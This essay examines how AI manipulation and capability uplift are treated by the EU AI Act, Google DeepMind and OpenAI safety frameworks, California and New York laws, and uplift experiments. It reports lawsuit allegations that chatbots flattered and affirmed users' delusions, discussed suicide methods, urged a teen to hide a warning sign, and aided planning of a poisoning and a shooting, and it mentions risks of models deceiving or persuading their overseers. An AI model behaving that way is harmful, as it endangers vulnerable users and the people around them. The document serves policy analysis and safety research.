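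The word "purposefully" is misleading, because nobody has to intend the manipulation. The European Commission explains that a system may learn manipulative techniques from its training data, or because people who rate its answers approve of them. One of its examples is a well-being chatbot designed to encourage healthy habits. The ban applies if the chatbot exploits users' weaknesses and pushes them to exercise without rest or water, and some could be expected to suffer heart attacks as a result, even though its maker intended none of this.

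Another example is a companion app that makes its users emotionally dependent and may contribute to suicidal behavior. The Commission cites *The Dark Side of AI Companionship*, the study of Replika conversations, for this example. Article 5 therefore covers the cases that Google DeepMind's definition of misuse leaves out.

Article 5 of the EU AI Act prohibits a chatbot from manipulating its users only if the manipulation causes or is likely to cause significant harm. The European Commission tells authorities to consider how severe and lasting the harm is, how many people it affects, how vulnerable they are and how its effects accumulate. Bruises and temporary discomfort usually don't qualify, while injury, death and incitement to crime do. Consumer and data protection law may still apply to manipulation that Article 5 doesn't prohibit.

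Authorities must also find a plausible causal link between the technique and the distorted behavior, and between that behavior and the harm. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* treats this as effectively a fifth condition and concludes that the threshold is high and in places highly subjective. The Commission wants authorities to interpret the bans narrowly because they carry the Act's heaviest fines, up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover.

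Much of Daniel's case would be open to dispute. His chatbot may have learned to agree with people because they rated agreement highly, which resembles one of the Commission's explanations. If he destroys the company's records, the harm is probably significant. But the chatbot's maker could reply that he was driven to it by losing his job, which the maker had no part in. The Commission accepts that a provider may be unable to foresee changes in a person's behavior that come from events in their private life. The maker could also say that any manipulation was incidental and that it had taken suitable precautions. That reply is stronger if the maker tested for sycophancy before release.

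In 2026 legislators added two bans to Article 5 that should be easier to enforce. They apply from 2 December 2026 and cover AI systems that make realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, and systems that generate child sexual abuse material. *The 2026 revision of the AI Act* (European Audiovisual Observatory, 2026) describes the ban on intimate images as depending on what the system produces and whether the person agreed. An authority can examine an image, but to show that a conversation was manipulative, it has to reconstruct how the conversation affected someone's judgment.

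### The case for a single threshold

People who favor a manipulation threshold mainly argue that it obliges a company to test for manipulation before release, when it can still change the model. This argument doesn't depend on the threshold catching everything. Google DeepMind assesses each new frontier model against its thresholds before the first external release, except for low-risk releases such as those to a few trusted testers. It also sets earlier alert levels to warn that a model may soon reach a threshold. If a model reaches a threshold, the company must write a safety case, an argument that it has reduced the severe risks to an acceptable level, and its governance body must accept the remaining risk before release.

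The European code, too, requires developers to carry out a full risk assessment before they put a model on the market. Article 5 requires no comparable tests, although the risk of a fine gives developers a reason to run some.

Without a threshold, a company can study manipulation one year and drop it the next. OpenAI removed persuasiveness as a risk category in 2025, as Axios noted in *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*. Google DeepMind added a threshold for manipulation that same year. King (2026) explains in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* that the company's new experiments form the basis for testing models such as Gemini 3 Pro, and that it has published the materials so that others can repeat the experiments. Google DeepMind therefore has both a threshold and testing, but this doesn't show that the threshold led to the testing. Flynn and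 colleagues describe the threshold as building on research the company had already done.

Defenders can also say that a framework for severe risks doesn't need to cover every harm. Google DeepMind presents its framework as one part of Google's wider safety practices and says other considerations may lead to stricter safeguards than the framework requires. King adds that the company tests separately for manipulation on dangerous topics such as terrorism and child safety. So it would be unfair to infer that Google ignores the harms the framework leaves out.

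This answers the objection only if the other policies cover the missing cases. King's examples are topics, and a policy organized by topic could miss Daniel, who spent most of his six weeks talking about his old job. Outsiders also have little means of checking. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* criticizes the company for not specifying who can block a release or when outside experts will take part. Those gaps matter more for manipulation than for CBRN weapons, because the manipulation threshold is exploratory and the company hasn't listed the "high stakes contexts" it applies to.

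A threshold also cannot be based on a single test. King reports that a model's success at manipulating people in one domain did not predict its success in another, so a reassuring result on investments is weak evidence that the model would fail to manipulate people about elections.

The propensity problem would be easier to fix. The company could add propensity to the misuse list, as it already has for misalignment, or assess unprompted manipulation separately. It could do the latter by counting manipulative cues, as Akbulut and colleagues do, but in ordinary conversations where nobody has given the model a goal.

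## The case for keeping influence out of catastrophic-risk frameworks

Some people in AI safety would rather remove manipulation from these frameworks than fix the thresholds for it. A catastrophic-risk framework can require a company to withhold a model or stop training it. Such heavy requirements make most sense for harms that are severe, predictable through testing, impossible without AI, and irreversible. Harm from influence seldom fits this description. It tends to build up over weeks, it varies between users, and much of it depends on how a company designs and sells its product. On this view, product policies, rules on model behavior, and consumer law are better tools.

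OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, is the clearest example of a developer that holds this position, and it began by doing the opposite.

### Persuasion in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

OpenAI (2023) published a beta version of its Preparedness Framework, its rules for catastrophic risks, in December. Persuasion was one of four tracked categories, along with cybersecurity, CBRN weapons and model autonomy. The company described these four as the minimum number of "tripwires" needed for any catastrophe it could reasonably envision.

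Each category had four levels. At the low level for persuasion, a model's output was about as convincing as a poor article, and at medium it matched a reputable newspaper's op-ed or a conversation with a random stranger. A model at the high level was as persuasive as a "country-wide change agent". At the critical level it could get almost anyone to act against their own natural interest. OpenAI reasoned that strong persuasion normally takes a lot of human effort, but a model could produce anything up to its own level at almost no cost. This is also why the recruiter with 5,000 conversations a month was dangerous. If a model was still at the high level after safeguards, OpenAI could not release it, and at the critical level it could not develop the model further.

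Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dropped persuasion and tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. According to *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI would now handle persuasion through its Model Spec (a public description of how its models should behave), limits on using its tools for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. The company also argued that many of the problems need society-wide solutions, such as laws on labelling the origin of AI content.

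Version 2 also has a second tier of "research categories", for capabilities that might cause severe harm but don't yet meet the criteria for tracking. Persuasion isn't one of them either, but two of them include abilities that OpenAI tested under persuasion in the beta version. The category for long-range autonomy now includes social engineering (tricking people into giving access or information), and the one for undermining safeguards includes deception. The framework therefore still covers a model that tricks an employee as part of a cyberattack, but no longer covers one whose only effect is on what people believe.

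OpenAI has kept the new list of tracked categories. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) said in August that the framework would change, but the reasons were cyber capabilities, monitoring and alignment. In November, OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) assessed the same three categories.

Manipulation has, however, returned in OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to show how the company complies with Californian and European rules. The document lists harmful manipulation as a systemic risk alongside cyber offense, CBRN and loss of control. The other three have tiers of increasing danger, but manipulation has none because OpenAI considers its approach "exploratory" and thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing before it. It's a little odd for OpenAI to call the area too new for tiers when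 it published four in 2023, although it called them speculative at the time. OpenAI (2026) said when announcing the document that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation for managing the most serious risks.

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, also left influence out, but for a different reason. Its Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 set thresholds for CBRN weapons and automated AI research. Anthropic acknowledged in the policy that highly persuasive models could be dangerous, but did not think it understood the capability well enough to make commitments about it. The 2025 revisions added no threshold for influence. Better measurement could answer Anthropic's objection but might not answer OpenAI's, which is partly about the kind of harm influence does.

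### The five criteria

OpenAI tracks a capability only if the risk meets five criteria. The company says persuasion doesn't fit them but doesn't say which ones it fails. The verdicts in the last two columns are therefore inferences from its definitions.

| Criterion | What OpenAI requires | Mass persuasion | Emotional reliance on a chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible | An identifiable path to severe harm | Yes, but a long one | Yes for one person; for thousands, only by adding up cases |
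| Measurable | Tests that closely track the potential for severe harm | In part | Tests can score the model's behavior, but not the harm |
| Severe | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Possible, for instance through a war | Only in total |
| Net new | Not achievable with the tools of about 2021 at that scale or cost, or by that actor | Probably, because of the cost | Doubtful, except in scale |
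| Instantaneous or irremediable | Harm that people feel at once, or that no feasible measure can remedy | Usually not | Usually not, but a suicide is both |

Persuasion is hard to measure. To test for the medium level in OpenAI's 2023 framework, researchers can give one group of volunteers an op-ed and another a model's text, but they can't recruit a country-wide change agent for comparison. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) quotes an anonymous AI safety researcher outside OpenAI who defended removing persuasion from the framework, partly because it is hard to evaluate before release. He also found it more "amorphous and ambivalent" than helping someone with a chemical attack. The ambivalence matters because the same skill could be used to recruit someone into a violent group or to talk them out of joining one.

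It is harder to deny that AI-enabled influence is new. OpenAI's definition counts an outcome as new if nobody could have achieved it before at the same scale or price, so old practices like propaganda can qualify if AI makes them cheaper, which is what worried the company in 2023. Emotional attachment to chatbots is less clearly new, since Replika already had devoted users before 2021.

The definition of severe harm does not require the deaths to happen together, so a thousand separate deaths a year would reach the "thousands" in two years. Slow harm fails mainly on the fifth criterion, because a company can usually change a product while the harm is still accumulating.

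### Tests outside the framework

OpenAI changed its product in this way in 2025. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) added emotional reliance and non-suicidal mental health emergencies to the company's baseline safety tests for future models. Those tests already covered suicide and self-harm. OpenAI says the emotional reliance test checks whether a model follows the company's policies on unhealthy dependence on ChatGPT. In OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, the August version of the default model scored 0.507 on this test and the October version scored 0.976, where 1 would mean no violations. The test conversations were deliberately difficult, so the August score doesn't mean that half of ordinary replies broke the policies.

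The company also revised its Model Spec to say that a model should respect users' real-world relationships and avoid affirming ungrounded beliefs that may be linked to distress. A chatbot that followed this guidance might have asked the Daniel who ran the servers whether he had talked to any of his friends. It might still have agreed with him about his managers, since his belief that his employer treated him badly isn't obviously ungrounded.

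This is fairly good evidence for the product-policy approach. OpenAI found a fault and changed the model within weeks, without having to prove that the fault could lead to a catastrophe. But the company created the test for the October update, too late to affect the August release. Keeping persuasion in the framework would probably not have helped, because the 2023 levels measured how convincing a model was, and a model can score low on that scale and still encourage a lonely user to rely on it.

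Such tests have since become routine. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports mental health tests with simulated users in its chapter on health, separate from the chapter on preparedness. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) adds a benchmark that OpenAI developed with more than 80 mental health experts. These tests differ from those for a tracked category mainly in the consequences of a poor result. If a model reaches a high threshold for biological weapons, OpenAI commits to withholding it until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. Its announcement about emotional reliance includes no score that would prevent a model's release.

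Misuse investigations deal with operators. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August 2026) reported that the company had banned accounts promoting a supposed expert institute in Israel. Investigators started from AI-generated social media posts and found a website with copied academic work and an index of national "sovereignty" that favored Russia. The campaign seems to have reached few people. No test before release could have caught it, because the deception concerned who was behind the institute, not how persuasive the model's sentences were. But this kind of investigation wouldn't have found Daniel's chatbot, because there was no operator to ban.

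### The split in state law

California regulates the two kinds of harm in separate statutes. SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers of the models trained with the most compute to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and to report critical safety incidents. Under the act, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage or loss.

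Besides causing a large enough loss, the incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a CBRN weapon, escaping the control of its developer or user, or acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or to crimes such as murder, extortion or theft. Theft includes theft by false pretenses, so a billion-dollar fraud, which is a form of influence, might qualify if a model ran it by itself. Persuading voters would not qualify, whatever the scale. Information that the public could already find elsewhere in much the same form would not qualify either. This exclusion works like a baseline in an uplift study.

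SB 243, which took effect at the same time, covers companion chatbots, which can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. It sets no minimum number of victims. Operators must tell users that they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person could be misled, and must have a protocol for preventing content that encourages suicide or self-harm. For users they know are minors, operators must also provide a reminder at least every three hours to take a break, and take measures against sexually explicit material. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. This is a consumer remedy, whereas SB 53 requires reports to the state.

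New York has a similar pair of laws. Its law on AI companions, in force since November 2025, requires operators to have a protocol for detecting and addressing suicidal thoughts and to notify users, at the start of a conversation and every three hours, that the companion isn't human. Its counterpart to SB 53 is the RAISE Act. The version the legislature passed in 2025 defined a "critical harm" as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage, caused by a CBRN weapon or by a model acting criminally without meaningful human intervention. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after legislators agreed to amend it in 2026 to follow California's law more closely.

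Separate laws can reach different companies. SB 53 doesn't apply to a small firm that builds a companion app on somebody else's model, but SB 243 does, which avoids the gap in the European code's safety chapter. Still, neither law does much in cases like Daniel's. He is an adult, isn't suicidal, and knows he's talking to software, so SB 243 would give him almost no protection, and wiping one logistics company's servers is unlikely to reach SB 53's $1 billion damage threshold. In New York he would get a notice every three hours that he's talking to software, but this seems unlikely to change his mind about his managers.

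### Persuasion that nobody wants to undo

Critics of OpenAI's decision have especially criticized the fifth criterion. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Zvi Mowshowitz concedes that the criterion has a sensible purpose, since a harm that people can deal with after it starts may not need this kind of framework. But he objects that people whom a model has persuaded may see nothing to correct. A model at the old critical level could presumably also convince them that it wasn't at that level. He thinks the problem starts well below that point, and that society can't be expected to cope with such a model by itself.

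The argument is strongest for a model that can persuade nearly everybody. If a model persuades half of a population, the other half can still object, publish evidence and vote. That protection is weaker when the model persuades the people who decide whether to keep it running, such as a company's managers or safety staff. It is weaker still in private conversations, where outsiders don't know there is anything to object to. Courtney Radsch, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, told Goldman and Kahn that persuasion may be "existentially dangerous" to children, to people who know little about AI, and in authoritarian states. Population-wide averages would hide the harm to the first two groups.

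Mowshowitz also complains that OpenAI did not even keep persuasion as a research category. He argues that a company needs to track a risk long before it becomes a problem, and that by the time persuasion clearly meets all five criteria, it may be too late to start.

### Many small harms

The aggregation argument is an objection to the size test itself. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model helps one attacker a year kill 60 people, and that a chatbot with a billion users leads one in a million of them each year to a suicide that wouldn't otherwise have happened.

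| | Incidents a year | Deaths per incident | Deaths a year | More than 50 deaths in one incident? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assisted attack | 1 | 60 | 60 | Yes |
| Chatbot influence | 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | No |

The chatbot causes almost 17 times as many deaths as the attacks but never meets SB 53's test. If the death rate were ten times higher, the chatbot would kill 10,000 people each year and still not meet the test. The number of users is realistic, since OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) puts ChatGPT's weekly users at more than one billion. The death rate is purely an assumption.

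The argument seems right about severity. A thousand deaths in separate homes are as bad as a thousand deaths in one building, but that doesn't mean the same rules would prevent both.

One obstacle is detection. At roughly the world's average suicide rate, about 90,000 of the billion users would die by suicide in a year anyway. The chatbot would raise that to 91,000, an increase of about 1%, which could easily be mistaken for ordinary variation from year to year. A test before release would be even less likely to find it. Testers can count bad replies, but to estimate deaths they would also need to know how often a bad reply leads to one.

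The total also has to account for deaths the chatbot prevents. If the same chatbot talked 1,500 other people out of suicide, withdrawing it would result in 500 more deaths overall. That wouldn't excuse the 1,000 deaths if the company could have prevented them, but it would be a reason to repair the chatbot rather than withdraw it, and such repairs are the role of product policy.

Rare catastrophes can also be much larger than the one in the table. A 1% yearly chance of an attack that kills a million people amounts to 10,000 expected deaths a year, ten times the chatbot's total. Which channel looks worse then depends on the probability of an attack that has never happened, and nobody knows that probability well.

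Defenders of separate treatment can also argue that governments already handle harms that add up to many deaths without calling them catastrophes. Cigarettes kill millions of people a year, and governments respond with taxes, advertising bans and packet warnings. The comparison offers limited reassurance, because those measures came many years after the evidence that smoking kills. A consumer remedy such as SB 243's also works only if an injured person, or a bereaved family like those now suing chatbot companies, can show what harm a conversation caused.

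### Would a wider framework lose force?

OpenAI says it set a high bar for severe harm so that the worst risks get attention in proportion to their size. A threshold has force because the company will stop when a model reaches it. In August 2026, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy, after a security incident and early evidence that its Astra model might reach the critical level for cybersecurity. It is hard to imagine a company doing this each time a model flatters its users too much. If the framework required it, staff would probably find ways to interpret the rule so that they didn't have to pause, and they could start treating the thresholds for weapons the same way.

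This is a good reason not to let every kind of influence block a release. It also helps explain why the old medium level had little effect, since, as Mowshowitz notes, any decent model would reach it and everyone had agreed that medium-risk models could be released.

The argument is much weaker against listing persuasion as a research category. That would commit OpenAI to work out how persuasion might cause severe harm, improve the measurements, and publish summaries where feasible, but it would not by itself delay a model. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology told Goldman and Kahn that it would be troubling if companies gave a risk lower priority just as their systems were getting closer to posing it. Unless companies publish persuasion measurements for successive models, outsiders can't easily tell whether that has happened.

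## The case that real conversations combine both

Separate treatment, a shared threshold and product policy all require someone to decide which kind of harm they are dealing with, which is difficult in some conversations. A chatbot can give a user a reason to act, reassurance and instructions within a few lines, and each can make the others more effective. On this view, an analyst who classifies the harm as only capability uplift or only behavioral influence misdescribes how it happened.

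The two versions of Daniel's story deliberately separate the channels. In a more realistic version, Daniel knows a little about the servers and is fairly angry. On Monday he complains about his managers and the chatbot agrees with him. On Thursday he asks which backups the company would miss most. The chatbot tells him and adds that anyone treated like that would want to know. The answer shows him what to attack, and the remark makes his question seem normal. He may also take the answer itself as approval, since people don't usually help with things they think are wrong.

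Older sources of help were less likely to both increase a person's capability and influence their behavior. *When The AI Says To Kill* (McHugh, 2026) describes James Perry, who killed three people in 1993 after studying a manual for contract killers and followed at least 20 of its instructions. A victim's father had hired him, so the manual provided his method but not his motive. The manual also could not respond to him, whereas a chatbot simulates empathy and adapts to signs of vulnerability. McHugh thinks this blurs the boundary between speech and persuasion.

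Four American cases show how far the argument holds. Each has led to lawsuits against OpenAI, and most of the details come from the plaintiffs' complaints, so they are only alleged. A fact counts as admitted if OpenAI concedes it, and as established if police or public records support it or neither side disputes it.

### Adam Raine

Adam Raine, a Californian high school student, died by suicide on April 11, 2025, aged 16, after months of using ChatGPT. His parents sued that August. In their *First Amended Complaint* they allege that he first used the chatbot for homework, came to treat it as his closest confidant, and from January 2025 received increasingly detailed answers about means of suicide. The complaint also shows the chatbot offering sympathy and good advice. In March it allegedly told him that the part of him that hesitated was "worth listening to". After a first attempt later that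 month, in a single conversation, it allegedly both consoled him and discussed what had gone wrong. Klempner fears that models will diagnose failures for people building weapons, and in this case the chatbot allegedly diagnosed a failure while comforting the user.

A few days later, according to the complaint, Adam wrote that he wanted to leave a warning sign in his room so someone would find it and try to stop him. The chatbot asked him not to, and wrote, "Let's make this space the first place where someone actually sees you." McHugh reports that Adam did as it asked.

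The advice on means would have raised the chance that an attempt was fatal. The request to hide the sign is harder to classify. It contained no technical information, so it counts as influence, but much of its effect may have come from his family losing a chance to step in. It could therefore have made an attempt more likely and a rescue less likely.

OpenAI gives a different account in a court filing reported by Claims Journal (2025). The company said that ChatGPT had directed Adam to "crisis resources and trusted individuals more than 100 times" and that a full reading of the chats shows it did not cause his death. OpenAI also said he told the chatbot that he had recurring suicidal thoughts for several years before using it, and that people he trusted had ignored his cries for help. The parents' complaint quotes him as writing that he had been suicidal since he was about 11. Both sides'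 documents therefore describe a boy who already had long-standing suicidal thoughts when he began using ChatGPT, though this doesn't settle whether he would have acted on them.

Nobody seems to dispute that the chatbot often pointed him towards help. His father saw such messages "again and again" in the chat, according to a New York Times article in the AI Incident Database. *Here's What A Teen Spoke To ChatGPT* (Mukesh, 2025) reports that The Washington Post counted 74 warnings against suicide in account data from the family's lawyers. OpenAI's total may differ because a message can suggest talking to a relative without warning against suicide. The complaint says that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 messages for self-harm. If each referral or warning answered a different flagged message, the chatbot responded this way to about one in four of them by OpenAI's count and one in five by the Post's.

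The total number of referrals does not show where they appeared in the conversations. Their placement matters because the complaint alleges that help-line numbers were repeatedly followed by detailed answers rather than refusals. OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) objects that the original complaint quoted "selective portions" of the chats, but does not deny the quotations. The company filed the transcripts under seal. The family later chose to keep only part of them sealed, leaving the court to decide what becomes public. Complete transcripts would show what came before and after each quoted message, but not what Adam read elsewhere or said to people in his life.

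### Stein-Erik Soelberg

Police and the state medical examiner found that Stein-Erik Soelberg, 56, killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, in Connecticut in August 2025 and then killed himself (Insurance Journal, 2025). He had spoken to ChatGPT for months about his fear that he was under surveillance and that people were trying to kill him.

According to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*, two lawsuits, one for his mother's estate and one for his own, allege that ChatGPT told him that he wasn't crazy, that he had computer chips implanted in his brain, that enemies were trying to assassinate him, and that his mother was spying on him and had tried to kill him. The reported allegations are about what he came to believe and include little or nothing about how to carry out a killing.

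If they are true, the chatbot mainly made him more likely to form an intention. It could have done so without approving of violence. A man who falsely believes that his mother has tried to murder him may attack her because he thinks he is defending himself. A safety test that checked only for encouragement of violence would miss this kind of influence.

Soelberg contributed a good deal to the conversation himself. His estate's complaint mentions a divorce in 2018 and a struggle with alcohol, and says he was "more than ready to believe" in the delusional world it describes. Mehta and colleagues found that users tend to start delusional talk and chatbots tend to sustain it, which fits these allegations but can't confirm them. Outsiders would need the full record to know whether he accused his mother and the chatbot agreed, or the chatbot suggested it to him, and the difference matters a great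 deal. The record would also show whether the chatbot ever urged him to see a doctor and, if so, what he did.

The same conversations may also have contributed to the two deaths in different ways. Daily Journal (2026) explains that the state case concerns the killing and the federal case concerns the suicide. The federal judge let both continue partly because the two deaths could have different causes. The delusion might explain why the son attacked his mother, while his suicide might have come from the delusion or from realizing what he had done.

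### The North Carolina suit

James Gates sued OpenAI on November 5, 2026, alleging that ChatGPT fed his estranged wife's delusions about him and then helped her plan to poison him. Daily Pioneer's *US man sues OpenAI* reports that prosecutors charged her in 2025 with attempted murder and food contamination, then dropped the case in April 2026, citing insufficient evidence. So it has not been established that anyone tried to kill him. OpenAI admits that it banned the user and gave information to law enforcement, but its reported statement does not describe the conversations.

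The complaint alleges that she first used the chatbot for work and household questions, then turned to it about her marriage, and that it became an "echo chamber and amplifier" for her fear that her husband was spying on her and would leave her and her children with nothing. It says she later asked about a poison, presenting her questions as a way to protect herself from him. Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot* says the suit accuses ChatGPT of crafting a "personalized plan" for the murder and for getting away with it. When she asked whether the poison would show up after a death, the chatbot allegedly replied, "you're asking it for exactly the right reason."

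If the allegations are true, the chatbot affected every link in the chain after the number of users. It strengthened a motive, made an attempt less frightening by discussing detection, and supplied knowledge that could make the attempt succeed. The channels also interacted, which the multiplied chain doesn't capture. If the complaint is right, the chatbot helped build up the belief that her husband was a threat, and that belief later made a request about poison look like self-defence, so influence would have weakened the safeguard against uplift.

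She came to the chatbot with a marriage heading for divorce and presumably some mistrust. The word "delusions" comes from the man she was divorcing, and a person in a divorce can be right to fear for her money. Gates says he found a handwritten note that began with reminders to clear the conversations and log out. If the note is what he says it is, the screenshots filed with the complaint may be only part of her conversations with the chatbot. The rest might show whether the suspicion or the agreement came first, but not whether anyone acted on the plan.

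### The Florida State University shooting

In April 2025 a gunman killed two people and wounded six at Florida State University. Phoenix Ikner, a student there, has pleaded not guilty to murder and attempted murder, and PBS (2026) reported in May that prosecutors intended to seek the death penalty. Prosecutors allege that ChatGPT advised him on what place and time of day would offer the most potential victims and which weapon to use, according to Fortune (2026). The widow of one victim sued in May. A survivor filed a federal suit in August against OpenAI and more than a dozen affiliated companies, as Sutton (2026) reports in *FSU shooting survivor sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT helped plan fatal campus attack*.

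OpenAI admits that ChatGPT gave "factual responses to questions" but denies the rest, and its denial addresses both channels. It says the information was widely available on the internet, which, if true, means the uplift over web search was small. It also says the chatbot "did not encourage or promote illegal or harmful activity", and if that is right, there was no encouragement to remove.

The alleged help would have affected an attack's success and, above all, its severity. Advice on when a building is crowded changes how many people are in danger, but in the simple chain, an attack counts as one harm whether it kills two people or ten. The baseline is unusually strong here because a student can see for himself when his own campus is busy.

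According to prosecutors, Ikner asked ChatGPT questions whose purpose is hard to mistake. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI told a federal court it could not have known what he planned. How damaging the questions look depends on their wording and how far apart he asked them. A news report can list in one sentence questions that a user asked over several weeks, among many others. The published accounts are much more specific about the alleged planning advice than about the alleged encouragement. The full record would show whether Ikner already intended an attack when he began the conversations, and whether anything the chatbot wrote strengthened that intention.

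### Removing one channel at a time

People who want to keep the channels apart can reply that a mixed conversation is still open to analysis. An investigator can ask what would have happened if the chatbot had given the same encouragement and no instructions, and then what would have happened if it had given the same instructions and no encouragement. Assuming that the plaintiffs' allegations are true, the answers might look like this:

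| Case | Without the instructions | Without the encouragement |
|---|---|---|
| Raine | An attempt might have been less likely to be fatal, unless he found the information elsewhere | His family might have seen the sign and stepped in |
| Soelberg | Probably no change | He might not have come to see his mother as an enemy |
| North Carolina | The mistrust might have remained without a plan | She might never have asked about poison |
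| Florida State | Perhaps a less deadly attack | Hard to say, because so little of the alleged encouragement is public |

The test works well for Soelberg. A filter on dangerous instructions would not have protected his mother, and seeing this doesn't require a theory of how the channels combine. The test would also work for the Florida State case if OpenAI's account is right, since only the instructions would be left to examine. In the Raine case, it can at least separate some of the messages. The request to hide the warning sign would have been harmful even if the chatbot had never answered a technical question.

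This test counts some harms twice when each channel multiplies the other. In the earlier example with invented numbers, the two channels together raised the expected harms from 2 to 8, and closing either one brought them down to 4. By this test, the instructions seem responsible for 4 harms and the encouragement for another 4, which makes 8, although the chatbot added only 6. Each 4 is the correct number of harms that removing one channel would prevent, but the two can't be added up as shares of the blame.

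The opposite failure occurs when one channel can stand in for the other. Suppose Daniel wants to wipe the servers but holds back because he doubts that he can get in. Either a technical walk-through or enough assurance that he's good at this sort of thing would make him try, and the chatbot gives him both. He would still have tried with only one of them, so the test shows no effect from either, even though he would not have tried without the chatbot. An investigator can catch this by also asking what would have happened without the chatbot.

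A harder problem is that earlier parts of a conversation can affect later ones. The test has the investigator imagine the same instructions without the encouragement, but without the encouragement in December, the user might never have asked for instructions in March. The North Carolina complaint describes such a sequence, in which the mistrust came before the questions. In a case like this, the test can still show that the encouragement mattered, but it can't show what the instructions would have done by themselves.

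It is also unclear what "without the encouragement" means. The chatbot could have said nothing, replied blandly, or told Adam Raine to let his family see the sign, or he might have turned to a person instead. The answer differs in each case. The television station WKBW quotes Reiley, a bereaved mother whose daughter had confided in ChatGPT, as saying that "we won't and can't know" whether her daughter would otherwise have been more inclined to confide in someone.

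The distinction can still help designers. They can often get a reasonable answer to whether a better filter or a less flattering model would have prevented a death, because they need to know only what each change would do. The argument from mixed conversations is much stronger against assigning a whole case to one channel, or saying that a death was 40% instructions and 60% encouragement. Soelberg's estate avoids that problem by asserting that the murder-suicide "would not have occurred but for" his relationship with ChatGPT, but even complete chat logs might not prove that claim about the whole relationship.

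### Lawsuits as evidence

In these cases, conversations containing both channels allegedly led to deaths, but the cases can't show how often this happens. A lawsuit is brought only if someone is harmed, the victim or relatives find the chats, and a lawyer thinks the claim is worth bringing. Adam Raine's parents say that ChatGPT's part in his death would have stayed hidden if they had not searched his devices, and other families may never look. Lawsuits also leave out conversations in which a chatbot talked someone out of suicide.

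The number of suits has grown quickly. A consolidation motion in San Francisco discussed eight cases, five of them wrongful-death claims, though The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) cautions that such a motion is "a partisan presentation". By December 1 there were 33 coordinated suits, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users in February, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). These figures work out to about one suit for every 27 million weekly users, but that ratio only measures how often people sue.

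A better denominator would be the people already in danger. OpenAI has estimated that 0.15% of some 800 million users, more than a million people, have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, according to WKBW. Some of them will die by suicide whatever the chatbot does. Researchers would have to compare these users with similar people who didn't use the chatbot to find its effect, and a collection of complaints doesn't include such a group.

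Counts in the press have the same weakness. McHugh cites a public database that connects 19 deaths to AI use between January 2025 and July 2026, but this doesn't show that AI use caused them. Tom's Guide's *Man sues OpenAI alleging ChatGPT helped his wife try to murder him* counts the North Carolina case as the tenth homicide that people have accused ChatGPT of abetting in less than two years, although James Gates is alive. A few cases become known by other routes, such as the Tumbler Ridge school shooting in Canada, where OpenAI staff had raised concerns beforehand, but those are selected too.

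Lawsuits probably also exaggerate how often the two channels occur together, because a plaintiff who doesn't know which theory a judge will accept has good reason to plead both. The North Carolina suit lists nine causes of action, according to Hindustan Times' *'She didn’t act alone'* (2026).

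## What experiments on added ability show

A court can only guess what someone would have managed without a chatbot, but an experiment can measure it as an average over many people. Researchers give an AI system to one group, withhold it from another, and set both groups the same task. Several developers decide which safeguards a model needs based partly on how much uplift it provides. According to Bengio and colleagues, multiple companies released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices trying to develop biological weapons. That is a reasonable ground for caution, but a test can also fail to rule out such help because it was too small.

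### The uplift ratio

Vaccaro and colleagues recommend comparing three conditions: people working without AI, the AI system working alone, and people working with the AI system. Their main measure is the uplift ratio:

U = human-with-AI performance ÷ human-alone performance

Suppose researchers give novices a week to break into a practice network. With search engines, 8 of 40 succeed (20%). With search engines and a chatbot, 14 of 40 succeed (35%), so U is 35 ÷ 20, or 1.75. The AI-alone condition shows whether the people contributed anything. If the model succeeds on 30% of its own attempts, the people improved on it slightly. If it succeeds on 60%, their involvement lowered the success rate, and the trial has underestimated what a user could achieve by letting the model work alone.

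Because U is a ratio, it doesn't show how likely success was to begin with. U is 5 when the chance of success rises from 0.2% to 1%, and also when it rises from 10% to 50%. With ten attempts a year, the first increase adds 0.08 expected successes and the second adds 4.

If nobody succeeds unaided, the denominator is zero and U is infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues call this a "novel-capability flag" and want it to trigger the highest level of scrutiny, because the AI system has enabled people to do something they couldn't otherwise do. The idea makes sense, but a small trial can raise the flag by chance. When none of 40 unassisted people succeed, their true success rate could still be as high as 7%. And if only one of the 80 participants succeeds, for reasons unrelated to AI, there is a 50% chance that this person was in the assisted group.

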